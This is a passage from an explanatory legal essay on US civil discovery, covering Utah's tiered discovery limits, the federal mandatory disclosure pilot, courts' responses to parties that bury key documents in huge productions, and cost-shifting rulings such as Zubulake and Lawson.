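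Cases ended sooner after the reform. By the evaluators' counts, about 37 percent of the earlier cases were still open after 360 days, compared with 29 percent of the later ones. The improvement was similar whether or not judges in a district already managed cases actively, which is some reason to credit the rules rather than the judges.

Settlements became more common, except in debt collection, and discovery disputes became less common in most kinds of case:

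| Cases with an answer | Settled before reform | Settled after | Discovery dispute before | Discovery dispute after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, debt collection | 18% | 19% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Tier 1, other | 30% | 43% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Tier 2, excluding family cases | 33% | 49% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Tier 3 | 38% | 56% | 18.3% | 10.9% |

Gross's prediction of more motions came true only for debt collection cases. Members of the state's rules committee suspected that collection lawyers were routinely filing motions to compel answers to their requests for admission. If so, lawyers with hundreds of near-identical cases had found an easy way to use an allowance meant for ordinary litigants. Debt cases are so numerous that the increase raised the overall rate of disputes from 4.7 to 5.9 percent.

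The declines elsewhere are based on small numbers of disputes. The drop from 6.2 to 1.7 percent was a drop from 28 cases with disputes to 7. The change in Tier 2 was not statistically significant, and the change in Tier 3 was only marginally so. The evaluators also followed the 2012 cases for one year less, so a dispute in a case's third year could show up only in the earlier group. Still, judges in the focus groups reported fewer discovery motions.

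Early disclosure may not explain the rise in settlements. The evaluators suggest that it gave both sides enough information to negotiate, but settlements also rose in cases where the defendant never answered, from 7 to 15 percent in Tier 2, and the parties in those cases had exchanged little information. The evaluators call this a possible "shadow effect", in which defense lawyers who knew about the new rules started negotiating at once. The rise could equally be due to something else that changed between 2011 and 2012. Utah was recovering from a recession and reorganizing its court staff, and the study has no comparison group from a state that did not change its rules.

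### How Utah's lawyers got around the caps

Lawyers seem to have responded to the tiers by claiming more money. Among cases with an answer, the share in Tier 1 fell from 66 to 61 percent, while Tier 2 grew from 32 to 36 percent and Tier 3 from 1 to 3 percent. The shift was much larger in injury and other tort cases, where Tier 1 fell from 74 to 41 percent. The tort comparison is shaky, because the number of tort cases with an answer nearly quadrupled between the two samples and the later cases may have differed in other ways.

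Court awards are better evidence than the amounts claimed, which plaintiffs choose themselves. In Tier 2, the share of judgments for less than $50,000 rose from 31 to 48 percent. Many of these plaintiffs had evidently put a Tier 1 case into Tier 2, which gave them ten interrogatories instead of none and five times as many deposition hours. The rule's text made this easy, since a plaintiff pays nothing extra for claiming a larger sum.

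Parties could also get around the caps by private agreement. They formally asked for extra discovery only 130 times in the later sample, and judges refused four of the requests they ruled on. Either the caps suited nearly every case, or lawyers were agreeing to exceed them without telling the court, as the judges in the focus groups strongly suspected. In the survey, lawyers reported keeping within the caps on questions and deposition hours at least about nine times out of ten. They also said neither side had conducted any formal discovery in about a third of Tier 1 and Tier 2 cases, which suggests the caps were generous enough for many people.

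Compliance with the deadlines was much worse. Among cases that went through discovery, lawyers reported finishing on time in 38 percent of Tier 1 cases, 25 percent of Tier 2 cases and no Tier 3 cases. If a lawyer exceeds a cap on questions, the other side can easily object, but both lawyers may welcome a missed deadline. Opponents partly enforce the limits that protect them, but someone else has to check the limits that protect the court or the client, and most of the judges had not told their staff to do so.

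The survey results are uncertain because only 19 percent of the lawyers who received the survey replied, and their memories were unreliable. Court records confirmed an agreement for extra discovery in only 10 of the 26 cases where lawyers reported one, and showed 21 other agreements that lawyers had not reported. In Tier 1, 47 percent of the lawyers who replied disagreed that the reform had lowered discovery costs, and 16 percent agreed. The National Center for State Courts collected estimates of litigation costs only after the reform, so it could not tell whether costs had fallen.

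There is one indirect sign that small cases became more affordable. In Tier 1 cases other than debt collection, the share with a lawyer on both sides rose from 42 to 61 percent, because more plaintiffs had hired one. Rules committee members thought lawyers were accepting cases they would once have refused for fear that discovery might cost more than the claim was worth. If that encouraged more people to sue, the effect was too small to reverse the earlier decline in the number of cases filed.

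Two and a half years is also a short time to judge a change in lawyers' habits, and several judges said they might take a generation or more to adapt. The State Justice Institute later funded a second study, covering cases filed from 2013 through 2019, to see whether the reforms had lasted. Its analysts have had to account for changes in the mix of cases and in tier assignments, because when plaintiffs move small claims into higher tiers, the cases in a tier are no longer comparable from year to year.

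### What the caps and the disclosure duty do about burying

The judges agreed that big law firms could no longer overwhelm small ones with excessive requests. This helps the answering side, but the evaluators did not count the pages produced, so their study cannot show whether burying opponents in documents became more or less common.

The caps probably would not reduce it. The scheduler could ask for all the email of eight managers in a single request and have nine requests left. Utah's proportionality standard might stop her, but the cap would not. The table also sets no limit on how much the company can send in response. If it sent her all 320,000 messages, her lawyers would need 6,400 hours to read them at 50 an hour. Six or seven people would have to work full time to finish the reading alone within the 180 days allowed for all their fact discovery. Unless the judge extends the deadline,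 it therefore makes over-production more effective.

The disclosure duty applies to the answering party, but it covers only evidence that the party may want to use. A company will not offer its own damaging memo at trial, so it need not disclose it. The penalty for nondisclosure, which is exclusion of the evidence, does not deter the company from hiding the memo because the company wants it kept out anyway. The penalty may also increase the volume of disclosure, because a cautious lawyer will list every document that might help rather than risk having one excluded.

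### The federal pilot on mandatory disclosure

A duty to disclose unfavorable evidence would address part of this problem. The 1993 federal disclosure duty covered documents relevant to certain disputed facts, whichever side they helped, and many lawyers objected that this made them work for their opponents. Since 2000 the duty has covered only material that a party may use to support its own case.

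The Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot revived the broader idea in two federal districts. It began in Arizona in May 2017 and in Northern Illinois a month later, and applied to most civil cases filed there over the next three years. Before seeking other discovery, each party had to disclose the information it knew of that was relevant to any claim or defense, even if the information was unfavorable or the party did not plan to use it. This included the names of people with knowledge, relevant documents, the facts and legal theories behind its position, and its calculation of damages. The first responses were due within 30 days of the first answer to the complaint, and electronic files up to 40 days after that. Parties could not opt out and still take discovery.

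The Federal Judicial Center supplied a checklist, a users' manual, and a video in which judges and lawyers from Arizona's state courts discussed their experience with similar disclosure. Arizona was a favorable place for the experiment because many of its lawyers already knew how to comply, so success there would not show that lawyers elsewhere would do as well. Emery Lee and Jason Cantone published the Center's final empirical report on the pilot in November 2022.

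The pilot's design is more promising than Utah's for preventing parties from withholding evidence. A company had to disclose a damaging memo even if nobody had asked the right question, which matters most to an employee who cannot know what her managers wrote to one another. Because a court order required the disclosures, a judge could penalize a party for leaving something out without first issuing another order. Both sides had the same duty to disclose, which was a heavier burden for the side with more documents.

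But the pilot did not limit how much a party could disclose. A party with too many documents to list individually could describe them by category, and a category such as "email between the warehouse managers" can include the important message along with thousands of others. The party also did not have to say which documents hurt its case most. A judge can punish a company for leaving a message out, once someone finds out that it exists, but a company that produces the message among 320,000 others has done what the order required.

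## Stopping a party from burying facts in what it produces

A company can hand over its one damaging memo among several hundred thousand harmless messages, and its opponent may never read it. How well this works depends mainly on how much it costs the opponent to review the messages.

### The arithmetic of burying

In this invented example, an engineer says a manufacturer fired her for reporting a safety defect, and 20 of the company's emails would prove it. The company could send her the 5,000 emails that concern the defect and her dismissal, or 500,000 that include the same 20. As in the earlier example, her lawyers pay $75 an hour for a reviewer who reads 50 documents an hour, or $1.50 a document.

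| | 5,000 emails | 500,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is decisive | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Time to read everything | 100 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Cost of reading everything | $7,500 | $750,000 |
| Chance that a random 1,000 include a decisive email | 99% | 4% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one | about 700 | about 70,000 |
| Cost of that sample | about $1,050 | about $105,000 |

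If reviewers read *n* documents at random out of *N*, each decisive document has a chance of *n*/*N* of being among them. With *k* decisive documents, the chance of finding at least one is therefore approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

A pile a hundred times larger needs a sample about a hundred times larger to give the same chance.

Her lawyers could instead read in random order and stop at the first decisive email. On average they would read (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) documents, which is about 240 in the small pile and 23,800 in the large one. Searching the large pile this way would cost about $36,000 on average. If finding one such email would add $75,000 to her expected recovery, random reading is worth starting only when the pile holds fewer than about 1,050,000 documents.

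Reviewers usually search before they read, and good searching undoes some of the burying. Suppose the engineer's search terms match one email in five and catch ten of the twenty. She then has 100,000 emails to read, and one in 10,000 is decisive. The gain is limited because the company knows the nickname its managers used for the defect and she doesn't. Cheaper reading would help her more. If an AI tool could read each email for 15 cents and judge it as well as a person would, the break-even pile would grow to about ten million documents, probably more than the managers in one dispute have written.

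Sending everything also saves the company money, because finding the 5,000 relevant emails would mean reading all 500,000, which would cost $750,000 at the same rates. A company with nothing to hide has the same reason to send everything, so volume alone is weak evidence of an intent to bury facts.

### What Rule 34 requires

In 1980 the rule-makers responded to burying by regulating how a party arranges the documents it produces. Under Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(i) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the responding party may choose between two methods. It can hand over documents the way it keeps them "in the usual course of business", or it can sort them under labels that match the other side's requests.

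In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Collins & Aikman Corp*, Judge Shira Scheindlin (2009) explained the assumption behind letting a company produce records either as it files them or with labels. A business that uses its records every day will keep them in some order, so the requesting party gets something usable either way.

The rule-makers added the sentence in response to complaints of deliberate burying, but it does not require proof of motive. A requesting party can win by showing only that the production has no order. In *Anderson Living Trust v. WPX Energy Production, LLC* (2014), Judge James Browning traced how courts extended the rule to massive productions in general, reasoning that size alone could make a production useless even if nobody had shuffled the documents.

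Whether the rule limits quantity is less clear. According to Browning, when documents were on paper, producing them in the usual course of business meant letting the other side into the warehouse without removing anything first. The rule allowed this very large production. Scheindlin, however, quoted the view that the rule forbids "simply dumping large quantities of unrequested materials" on the requesting party along with what it asked for.

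The responding party has to prove that it produced documents the way it keeps them, and a lawyer's assurance is not enough. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal (2014), in *Venture Corporation Ltd. v. Barrett*, expected at a minimum to see the files arranged by the employee they came from, or at least by company. He adopted an earlier court's list of what a producing party should supply:

- the person from whom each document came
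- whether the company keeps it on paper or electronically
- an assurance that the documents are in their original order
- a general description of the filing system.

The most detailed guidance on electronic files is in *Money Mailer, LLC v. Brewer* (W.D. Wash. 2020). The simplest method is to hand over the storage device or an exact copy. A party that sends individual files should leave them in their original format and include the file names and folder paths, so the other side can rebuild the folders. For email, the useful information is the date, sender, recipients and subject line.

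A party can lose the usual-course option because of how it handled its files. *Recent Decisions Limit “Usual Course” Production Under Rule 34* (Wharton, Johnson and Betta, 2009) describes *Ak-Chin Indian Community v. United States*, in which a tribe sued the government for mismanaging its trust assets. The government had moved old records to an archive and re-indexed them by box. Using the index, the tribe could not reliably find the records of a particular tribe, and similar searches sometimes gave inconsistent results. The court ruled that the government was now keeping these documents "in the usual course of storage", and ordered it to organize and label them. Scheindlin similarly held that records gathered in an investigation do not qualify, because an investigation is not a routine activity that gives people a reason to file predictably.

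Wharton and her co-authors, who practiced at a large law firm, advised companies to preserve information about where each archived document came from and to set standard procedures for internal investigations. Companies that follow this advice can still use the cheaper method of production, and their opponents also benefit because they receive files they can sort.

But a company can meet all of these tests and still bury important facts. The engineer's employer could send complete mailboxes, in date order, with every sender and subject line intact. The engineer could sort the emails by manager or by month, but only one in 25,000 would be decisive.

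Rule 33(d), on written questions (interrogatories), is stricter. A party may answer a question by pointing to its business records only if finding the answer there would be about equally hard for both sides, and it must identify the records in enough detail for the other side to locate them as easily as it could. In *Kipperman v. Onex Corporation*, Judge J. Owen Forrester (2009) applied this to an investment company that had answered questions about particular payments by listing ranges covering thousands of documents. He told it to answer in plain English. Rule 34 has no equal-burden test. If it did, a party that had already found the important documents in its own files would have to show the other side where they were.

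### Whether the rule covers electronic files

Most documents that companies produce today are electronic, and Browning decided that the duty to organize does not apply to them. The plaintiffs in *Anderson Living Trust*, who were suing gas producers, complained that they could not tell which of some 20,000 pages answered which request, or whether some requests had gone unanswered. Browning at first ordered the companies to match page numbers to requests, but he reversed himself in March 2014 after reading more about the history of the rule.

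His argument depends on the 2006 amendments. Before then, Rule 34's definition of "documents" included electronic data. The Committee made electronically stored information a separate category with its own provision, Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(ii). That provision governs the form of the files. Unless instructed otherwise, a party may send them in the form in which it ordinarily maintains them or in another "reasonably usable" form. Browning concluded that the organizing duty now covers only paper. He thought the rule-makers expected people who receive searchable files to sort them themselves, at their own expense. He relied heavily on John Rabiej, whose office had supported the Committee when it drafted the amendments.

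Browning acknowledged that the "vast majority of courts" disagreed with him. Those courts apply both provisions to electronic files, one to the form of each file and the other to the arrangement of the whole set. The Committee wrote in its 2006 Note that a request for "documents" should ordinarily be understood to include electronic information. Browning also conceded that a party can jumble electronic files as easily as paper by removing them from their folders.

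Seven months later, Grewal applied the majority view. He held that even if the parties had agreed to exchange PDF files, which he doubted, that agreement would settle only the form of production, and the producing party would still have to preserve or add some organization.

Browning's argument is strongest when the requesting party knows what words to search for, which the engineer does not. The majority's reading also adds little work for a careful producing party, because a lawyer who reads a document to decide whether it answers a request can record the request number at the same time. The gas producers replied that many files answered several overlapping requests and that sorting them afterwards would take a long time. That is a fair objection to labeling after the review, but a weaker one to labeling during it. The 2015 amendments did not change the wording of either provision, so the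 disagreement persists.

### How judges have responded to document dumps

*Collins & Aikman* had the largest production of the cases discussed here. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused an auto supplier and its former chief executive, David Stockman, of accounting fraud. In response to Stockman's 54 document requests, the SEC sent him 1.7 million documents (10.6 million pages) in 36 databases and said that he could search them as well as it could.

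The agency's lawyers had already sorted documents into about 175 folders that matched the factual claims in the complaint. They refused to hand over the folders, arguing that the selection would reveal their legal thinking. Scheindlin disagreed, since the complaint had already disclosed what the agency claimed had happened. She called it "patently inequitable" to make Stockman search ten million pages for documents that his opponent had already found. She ordered the agency to produce the folders that answered his requests, which was easy because the sorting was done.

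In the same dispute, the SEC had refused to search its own email and had limited another search to three divisions. According to Justia's docket summary for *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collins & Aikman Corporation*, Scheindlin also ordered the agency to negotiate a search protocol.

The production in *Venture* was much smaller, about 41,000 pages, but less organized. Two companies were suing an inventor, James Barrett, over the ownership of three patents. They sent him a flash drive and an email full of files, with no index and nothing to show whose files they were. The companies said Barrett's lawyer had agreed by phone to accept documents in bulk. Their only evidence was a statement one of their own lawyers wrote months later, after Barrett had gone to court.

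Grewal called a document dump "at best inefficient and at worst a tactic". He gave the companies 21 days to add searchable text and either label the documents or supply the missing information about their sources. He refused to make the companies pay Barrett's legal fees, because Barrett had wrongly insisted that labeling was always required and had waited too long to complain.

Judges still order parties to redo productions filled with irrelevant documents. Michael Berman, writing for EDRM, a group that publishes on electronic discovery, quotes from *Pincus Law Group v. MJ Connections*, a contract dispute that a New York federal court considered in April 2025. The law firm had produced about 12,000 pages that its opponent could not search, and the opponent said that 90 percent of them were irrelevant. They included resumes, minutes of non-profit organizations and eviction notices from Florida.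 The opponent asked for a new production or its legal fees. The firm replied that it had nothing to hide and was committed to transparency, but the judge ordered it to produce the documents again in searchable form, without the irrelevant material.

A requesting party that complains about the volume of documents it receives does worse when it has fought for a broad search. Magistrate Judge Becky Thorson (2018) considered such a complaint in *Murphy v. Minnesota Department of Human Services* (also known as *Murphy v. Piper*). The plaintiffs received 169,476 documents, or about 2.6 million pages, 38 days before the deadline for questioning witnesses. These made up 72 percent of everything the department had produced. At 50 documents an hour, about eleven people would have had to read eight hours every day to finish by the deadline. The plaintiffs asked to reopen depositions and to bar the department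 from using some of the documents.

Thorson refused both requests. She also declined to call the production a document dump, because she saw no evidence that the department meant to mix irrelevant documents with relevant ones. The plaintiffs had argued hard for records going back to 2009, and she told them to "be careful what you ask for." The department had warned them that a "substantial production" was coming, and its cover letter identified which requests certain documents answered. The plaintiffs had not asked how large the production would be or sought more time.

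Her reasoning was generous to the department on one point. While arguing that the search was too burdensome, the department had told her that the plaintiffs' terms matched 70,561 documents. She held that this was an estimate of burden, not a promise about the size of the production, and that the plaintiffs could have asked what it covered. Under that reasoning, the party that has the data faces no penalty for giving its opponent a misleading idea of the volume.

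Chief Magistrate Judge Tu Pham (2020), in *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. 50 North Front St. TN, LLC*, came closest to penalizing over-production itself. After an earlier dispute, the court had set the search terms and listed the employees whose email 50 North had to search, and had told the company to review the results and produce the responsive ones. The company ran the searches, removed privileged documents and sent the rest, about 800,000 pages. Of the first hundred documents, 49 were irrelevant, including emails about renovations to a tattoo parlor in Ohio. Raymond James hired a team of lawyers to read the production document by document.

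50 North blamed the breadth of the search terms that Raymond James insisted on. Pham said this had no bearing on whether 50 North had to review the results. He granted Raymond James at least part of its review costs but left the amount open, because keyword searches might have removed much of the irrelevant material more cheaply. He also doubted that Rule 34 would let a party skip this review in a large electronic production, though he did not have to decide the question.

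Courts also use labeling orders against parties that have produced too little. In *Arizona v. Lansky*, a suit by state attorneys general over robocalls, in 2026 a court ordered a defendant to produce files in their original format, keep attachments with their emails and indicate which request each document answered. The National Law Review reports that her production had been incomplete and had violated the court's order on electronic files. If she had searched and found nothing, she had to say so in writing.

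### From re-production to default judgment

The available remedies, from mildest to most severe, are roughly these.

1. An order to negotiate. K&L Gates' *Trusz v. USB Realty Investors LLC* summarizes a 2010 case in which a defendant produced 4,004,183 pages and blamed overbroad requests. The court told both sides to agree on how to reduce the volume and said it would appoint a special master, an outside expert who manages discovery for the judge, if they could not.
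2. Re-production, with labels, with information about sources, or without the irrelevant material.
3. The cost of the motion. A judge normally makes the losing side of a motion to compel pay the winner's expenses unless its position was reasonable.
4. The cost of reading what the other side should not have sent, as in *Raymond James*.
5. Damage to the party's case. A judge can treat disputed facts as proved, bar the party from using certain evidence or strike out its pleadings.
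6. Dismissal of a plaintiff's case, or a default judgment, which makes a defendant lose without a trial.

The harshest of these remedies come from Rule 37(b)(2)(A), which applies to a party that has disobeyed a discovery order. A party that has broken only Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(i) has not disobeyed an order. Raymond James could recover its costs because the company had ignored specific instructions from the court. In *Murphy*, Thorson found that the scheduling order set no date by which the department had to finish most of its production, so the department had not clearly violated anything.

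Under Rule 26(g), the signature requirement added in 1983, a judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both if the lawyer signs an unreasonable response without substantial justification. The requesting party does not need an earlier court order, and an unreasonable production can violate the rule even if nobody meant to hide anything.

Yet Grewal, Thorson and Pham decided their cases without mentioning Rule 26(g). One reason may be that the lawyer signs the written response and not the documents, so a party can argue that the certification does not cover how it produced them. A requesting party that complains of a document dump would still do well to cite the rule, because it is the only provision that both covers unreasonable responses in general and requires a sanction.

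The largest payment in these cases, $1,022,700 in *Kipperman*, was for how the defense handled email, not for volume. The trustee of a bankrupt company's litigation trust had sued the investment firm Onex and asked for a default judgment. Defense lawyers told Judge Forrester that nobody knew whether Onex's backup tapes held any relevant email, although both sides had already seen 18 relevant emails that were probably on them. He ordered Onex to search two tapes. It searched only seven mailboxes and blacked out whatever it considered irrelevant. He later found that some of the most interesting evidence in the case came from email.

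Forrester condemned the false statements and the disobedience, and told the defense that it was "a millimeter away" from having its answers struck. Much of the email also came late, while the trustee's lawyers were already questioning key witnesses. He was sympathetic about the size of the production, noting "the overproduction that often comes with e-mail production".

| Ruling | Pages produced | What the judge faulted | Result |
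|---|---|---|---|
| Scheindlin, *Collins & Aikman* | 10.6 million | Over-production without organization; refusing to search | Produce the sorted folders; negotiate a search |
| K&L Gates on *Trusz* | 4 million | Lack of cooperation on search terms | Negotiate |
| Grewal, *Venture* | 41,000 | No organization | Re-production; fees refused |
| Thorson, *Murphy* | 2.6 million | Nothing sanctionable; the complaint was about volume and lateness | Motion denied |
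| Pham, *Raymond James* | 800,000 | Over-production in breach of an order | Some or all of the review cost |
| U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Money Mailer* | Thousands | Nothing in the production | Requesting party pays |
| Berman on *Pincus* | 12,000 | Irrelevant and unsearchable documents | Re-production |
| National Law Review on *Lansky* | Too few | Withholding and breach of an order | Produce and label |
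| Forrester, *Kipperman* | Hundreds of thousands | False statements and disobedience | $1,022,700 |

### Why heavy penalties are rare

In seven of these rulings, the judge responded to a complaint about volume or disorder, and the producing side had to pay for the other side's document review only in *Raymond James*. We can't estimate a rate from these cases because they are published rulings that lawyers found worth discussing, but the obstacles in them are likely to be common.

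Intent is hard to prove because a company that sends everything because sorting is expensive behaves like one that sends everything to hide a memo. Telling them apart usually takes an internal message about the plan, and lawyers' discussions of strategy are normally privileged. Rule 34 does not require intent, but Thorson cited its absence in declining to call the production a document dump. She noted that she could impose some sanctions without bad faith, but that judges in her circuit must find bad faith before awarding legal fees under their inherent authority rather than a specific rule.

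Showing that a production is mostly irrelevant is much cheaper than finding what is hidden in it. For $150, the engineer's lawyers can read a random 100 of the 500,000 emails and estimate the irrelevant share to within about ten percentage points. Raymond James used its opponent's first hundred documents this way, though they were not a random sample. The defendant in *Money Mailer*, Wade Brewer, gave no examples. He ignored the other side's right to produce files as it kept them, and he had not raised his complaint about missing file information when the lawyers conferred. After the company showed that its production was in order, he dropped his objections to about 95 percent of it, and Judge Robert Lasnik ordered him to pay the company's costs of opposing the motion.

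Broad search terms also give the producing party an excuse for producing irrelevant documents, as they did in *Trusz*, *Murphy* and *Kipperman*. The excuse is partly fair, because a requesting party that insists on a term matching every company newsletter should expect to receive the newsletters. But a search term only finds candidates, and someone still has to decide which of them are responsive to the request. The excuse failed in *Raymond James* because the court had already assigned that decision to the producing party.

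Judges also tend to choose re-production because it repairs the harm they can see. It is a poor deterrent. Suppose that sorting the documents honestly costs *S*, that a judge catches a dump with probability *p*, and that the judge then orders a proper production and adds a penalty *F*. Dumping costs the company *p*(*S* + *F*) on average, which is less than *S* whenever

*p* < *S*/(*S* + *F*)

With no penalty, dumping costs less than sorting unless the judge is certain to act. If the penalty equals the cost of sorting, dumping costs less if judges act less than half the time. If they act one time in four, the penalty must exceed three times the cost of sorting to make dumping more expensive. In the engineer's case that is $2.25 million, more than twice what Forrester imposed for much worse conduct. The calculation leaves out what the company gains by keeping the 20 emails hidden, which makes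 dumping more attractive, and the risk that its lawyers lose the judge's trust, which makes it less attractive.

A party that buries facts also gains from delay, because by the time a judge orders a new production, the requesting party may already have questioned the witnesses using only unsorted documents, as Barrett did.

### What the 2015 text does not forbid

The proportionality requirement in Rule 26(b)(1) does not stop a party from burying facts, because it restricts only the party making the request. If the engineer asks for one year of email and the company sends ten, the rule does not prohibit the extra nine. A better argument would use Rule 26(g), which covers responses as well as requests.

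The 2015 changes to Rule 34 concern objections and timing. EDRM's copy of the Committee Note says that a party producing documents in stages should give the beginning and end dates. The department in *Murphy* had given April 30 as the end date for producing most of its electronic documents, and the big delivery came eight days later. An end date helps the other side plan but does not reveal how much is coming.

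Judges who object to over-production therefore tend to appeal to the purpose of the rules. Pham quoted a California ruling that a party may not "frustrate the spirit of the discovery rules" by producing a large volume of documents it never reviewed. The judge in *Pincus* wrote that the rules are not meant to permit producing documents with little or no relevance.

Limits on requests could still help indirectly, since a company answering a narrow request has less excuse for a broad production. But this depends on the company staying within the request. 50 North sent 800,000 pages after a court had set both the search terms and the mailboxes to search.

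A judge can act in advance to stop a party from burying facts, because the production procedures in Rule 34(b)(2)(E) apply "unless otherwise stipulated or ordered by the court". A court order can require the producing party to review the search results for relevance, to label what it sends by request, and, a month before the first deposition, to state how many documents it expects to produce. If the party then sends everything, it has disobeyed an order, and the judge can impose any of the penalties in Rule 37(b).

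## Deciding who pays for discovery

Each side normally pays its own costs in federal discovery. Cost-shifting means making the requesting party pay some or all of the responding party's costs. Federal judges can order it but seldom do. It is separate from the fees judges award as a penalty for breaking the rules.

### The presumption that the responding party pays

Lawyers trace the default to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oppenheimer Fund, Inc. v. Sanders* (1978). Investors suing a mutual fund needed the names and addresses of about 121,000 other investors to notify them of the lawsuit. The fund's record-keeper would charge more than $16,000 to compile the list. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the investors who sued should pay, because notifying the others was their job and hiring the record-keeper would cost them no more than it would cost the fund.

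Powell thought the discovery rules did not apply, because the investors wanted the names to send notices, not to prove anything. He mentioned discovery only as a rough analogy. Under the discovery rules, he wrote, "the presumption is that the responding party must bear the expense", although a judge could protect that party from "undue burden or expense" by making the requesting party pay. The case is the leading authority for that presumption, even though the investors had to pay for the information they requested.

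The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), an advocacy group, calls the presumption dictum, meaning a remark the Court did not need to make to reach its decision. This reading is fair, but it matters less now that the federal rule-makers have endorsed the presumption.

In 2000 the Advisory Committee narrowly rejected a proposal to write cost-shifting into the rules. The 2006 amendments allowed cost-shifting for electronic files that are not reasonably accessible. In 2015 the Committee added "the allocation of expenses" to Rule 26(c)(1)(B), which lists the terms a judge can set in a protective order.

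*Cost Shifting in Federal Court Discovery*, an article by the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, reprints the Committee Note on that change. Judges already had the power to shift costs, and the Committee wanted to discourage parties from contesting it. The Committee added that recognizing the power "does not imply that cost-shifting should become a common practice", and that courts and parties should keep assuming that the responding party ordinarily pays.

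### The seven factors in Zubulake

The test that judges most often use for cost-shifting comes from a case decided before the 2015 amendment. Laura Zubulake, who sold Asian equities at the investment bank UBS and earned about $650,000 a year, sued the bank for sex discrimination and retaliation. UBS gave her about 100 pages of email. She knew there was more because she already had about 450 pages, including messages UBS should have produced. The missing email was on backup tapes, and UBS estimated that restoring them would cost $175,000, not counting its lawyers' time to review the email.

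In May 2003, Judge Scheindlin held in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003) that judges should consider making the requesting party share the cost only for data that is hard to reach, such as backup tapes or erased files. She ordered UBS to pay for searching the email it kept on optical disks, which it could search easily.

Judges in New York had been using an eight-factor test from an earlier case, and Scheindlin noticed that every reported ruling under it had shifted costs. She thought the test undercut the presumption that the party producing the documents pays. She added the amount in controversy and the importance of the issues, dropped the factor on why a company had kept the data, and merged two factors that overlapped. She ranked the resulting seven factors roughly by weight so that judges would not simply count them.

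She wanted evidence before applying them, and ordered UBS to restore five tapes of Zubulake's choosing. In July Scheindlin used the results to work through the list:

1. How specifically the request targets relevant information. Zubulake had narrowed her request to five employees and about two and a half years. The five tapes held 6,203 different emails, and UBS judged about 600 to be responsive. She presented 68 as highly relevant. They showed a supervisor who disliked her, but none showed that this was because she was a woman. This factor weighed against shifting.
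2. Whether the information is available elsewhere. The five tapes produced 853 pages, against the 100 that UBS had first produced. There was also evidence that the supervisor had deleted important messages, including one that told a colleague how to word a complaint about Zubulake. This weighed slightly against shifting.
3. The cost compared with the amount in controversy. Restoring and searching the other 72 tapes would cost $165,954.67. Zubulake put her damages at $15 million to $19 million and UBS put them at no more than $1,265,000. Even on the bank's figure the cost was about 13 percent of the claim, and Scheindlin thought the case could be worth several million dollars. This weighed against shifting.
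4. The cost compared with each side's resources. UBS had earned about $716 million in a single quarter, and Zubulake had been out of work for nearly two years. But plaintiffs' law firms sometimes advance large sums when they expect a large recovery, so this factor weighed against shifting without ruling it out.
5. Who can control the cost, and who has a reason to. UBS had chosen the vendor, and Zubulake could not narrow her request any further. This was neutral.
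6. The importance of the issues. Discrimination is important, but Scheindlin reasoned that if she counted it here she would have to count it in every discrimination case. This was neutral.
7. Which side benefits more from the information. Zubulake did, as requesting parties nearly always do. This factor favored shifting, but it carried the least weight.

Scheindlin made Zubulake pay a quarter of the cost of restoring and searching the tapes. She kept the share below half because the factors favored Zubulake overall and a large bill could discourage people with good claims. She still made Zubulake pay something because nobody knew whether the other tapes held direct evidence of discrimination.

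| Remaining 72 tapes | Estimated cost | Zubulake's share | UBS's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring and searching | $165,954.67 | $41,488.67 | $124,466.00 |
| Lawyers' and paralegals' review | $107,694.72 | $0 | $107,694.72 |
| Total | $273,649.39 | $41,488.67 | $232,160.72 |

UBS had asked Zubulake to pay the whole cost. She had to pay about 15 percent of it, because Scheindlin held that the responding party should always pay for its own review. Scheindlin reasoned that the side that chooses how to do the work should pay for it. UBS had used a senior associate at $410 an hour where a junior lawyer might have done. It could also have agreed with Zubulake to skip the review and take back any privileged message sent by mistake.

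The 25 percent figure is hard to derive from the factors, since only the least important one favored shifting any of the cost. Scheindlin acknowledged that the division was a matter of judgment and fairness. Her sampling method is more useful to other judges than the figure. Restoring, searching and reviewing the five tapes cost $19,003.43, about 7 percent of the estimate for the rest, and provided evidence of what the tapes held in place of both sides' guesses.

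### Lawson's bill for machine-assisted review

In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (Mitchell, 2020), a magistrate judge in Kansas made a requesting party pay far more. Larry Lawson had retired as chief executive of Spirit, which makes large aircraft structures, under an agreement not to work for a competitor for two years. He then advised an investment firm, Elliott, that was trying to replace directors at Arconic, a metal parts maker. Spirit stopped paying him and he sued. Much of the case depended on whether Spirit's and Arconic's businesses overlapped.

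Lawson asked for the email of 69 people and their assistants. His search terms included "Elliott", although Spirit had more than 60 current or former employees with that name or one like it. Mitchell limited him to ten people and warned that she would at some point begin shifting costs. She told both sides to look for search terms that would make about 85 percent of the results responsive. Lawson chose seven people who were not on Spirit's list of those most likely to have relevant email, and sent 803 search terms. In a sample of the results, 7.8 percent were responsive. Mitchell then cut him to 25 terms, which matched about 322,000 documents, and an average of 5.1 percent of the next sample was responsive.

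Lawson then asked for technology-assisted review, in which software learns from documents that people have classified and ranks the rest for people to read. Spirit had found that interviewing employees and collecting specific files worked better. It had produced about 39,000 pages that way, and it doubted more review of the email was worth the money. Mitchell let the review go ahead on the understanding that Spirit could ask her to make Lawson pay for it. Only 3.3 percent of the documents were responsive, and those added little to what Spirit had already produced.

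In June 2020 she ordered Lawson to pay for the review. She found that Spirit had already paid its fair share for discovery on this subject and that Lawson had persisted with a set of documents he knew to be mostly irrelevant. In October she fixed the amount at $754,029.46. According to eDiscovery Today's *Court Awards Defendant Over $750K in TAR Costs Shifted to the Plaintiff* (2020), Spirit had asked for $791,700.21, so she allowed about 95 percent. The award comes to about $2.34 per document in the set.

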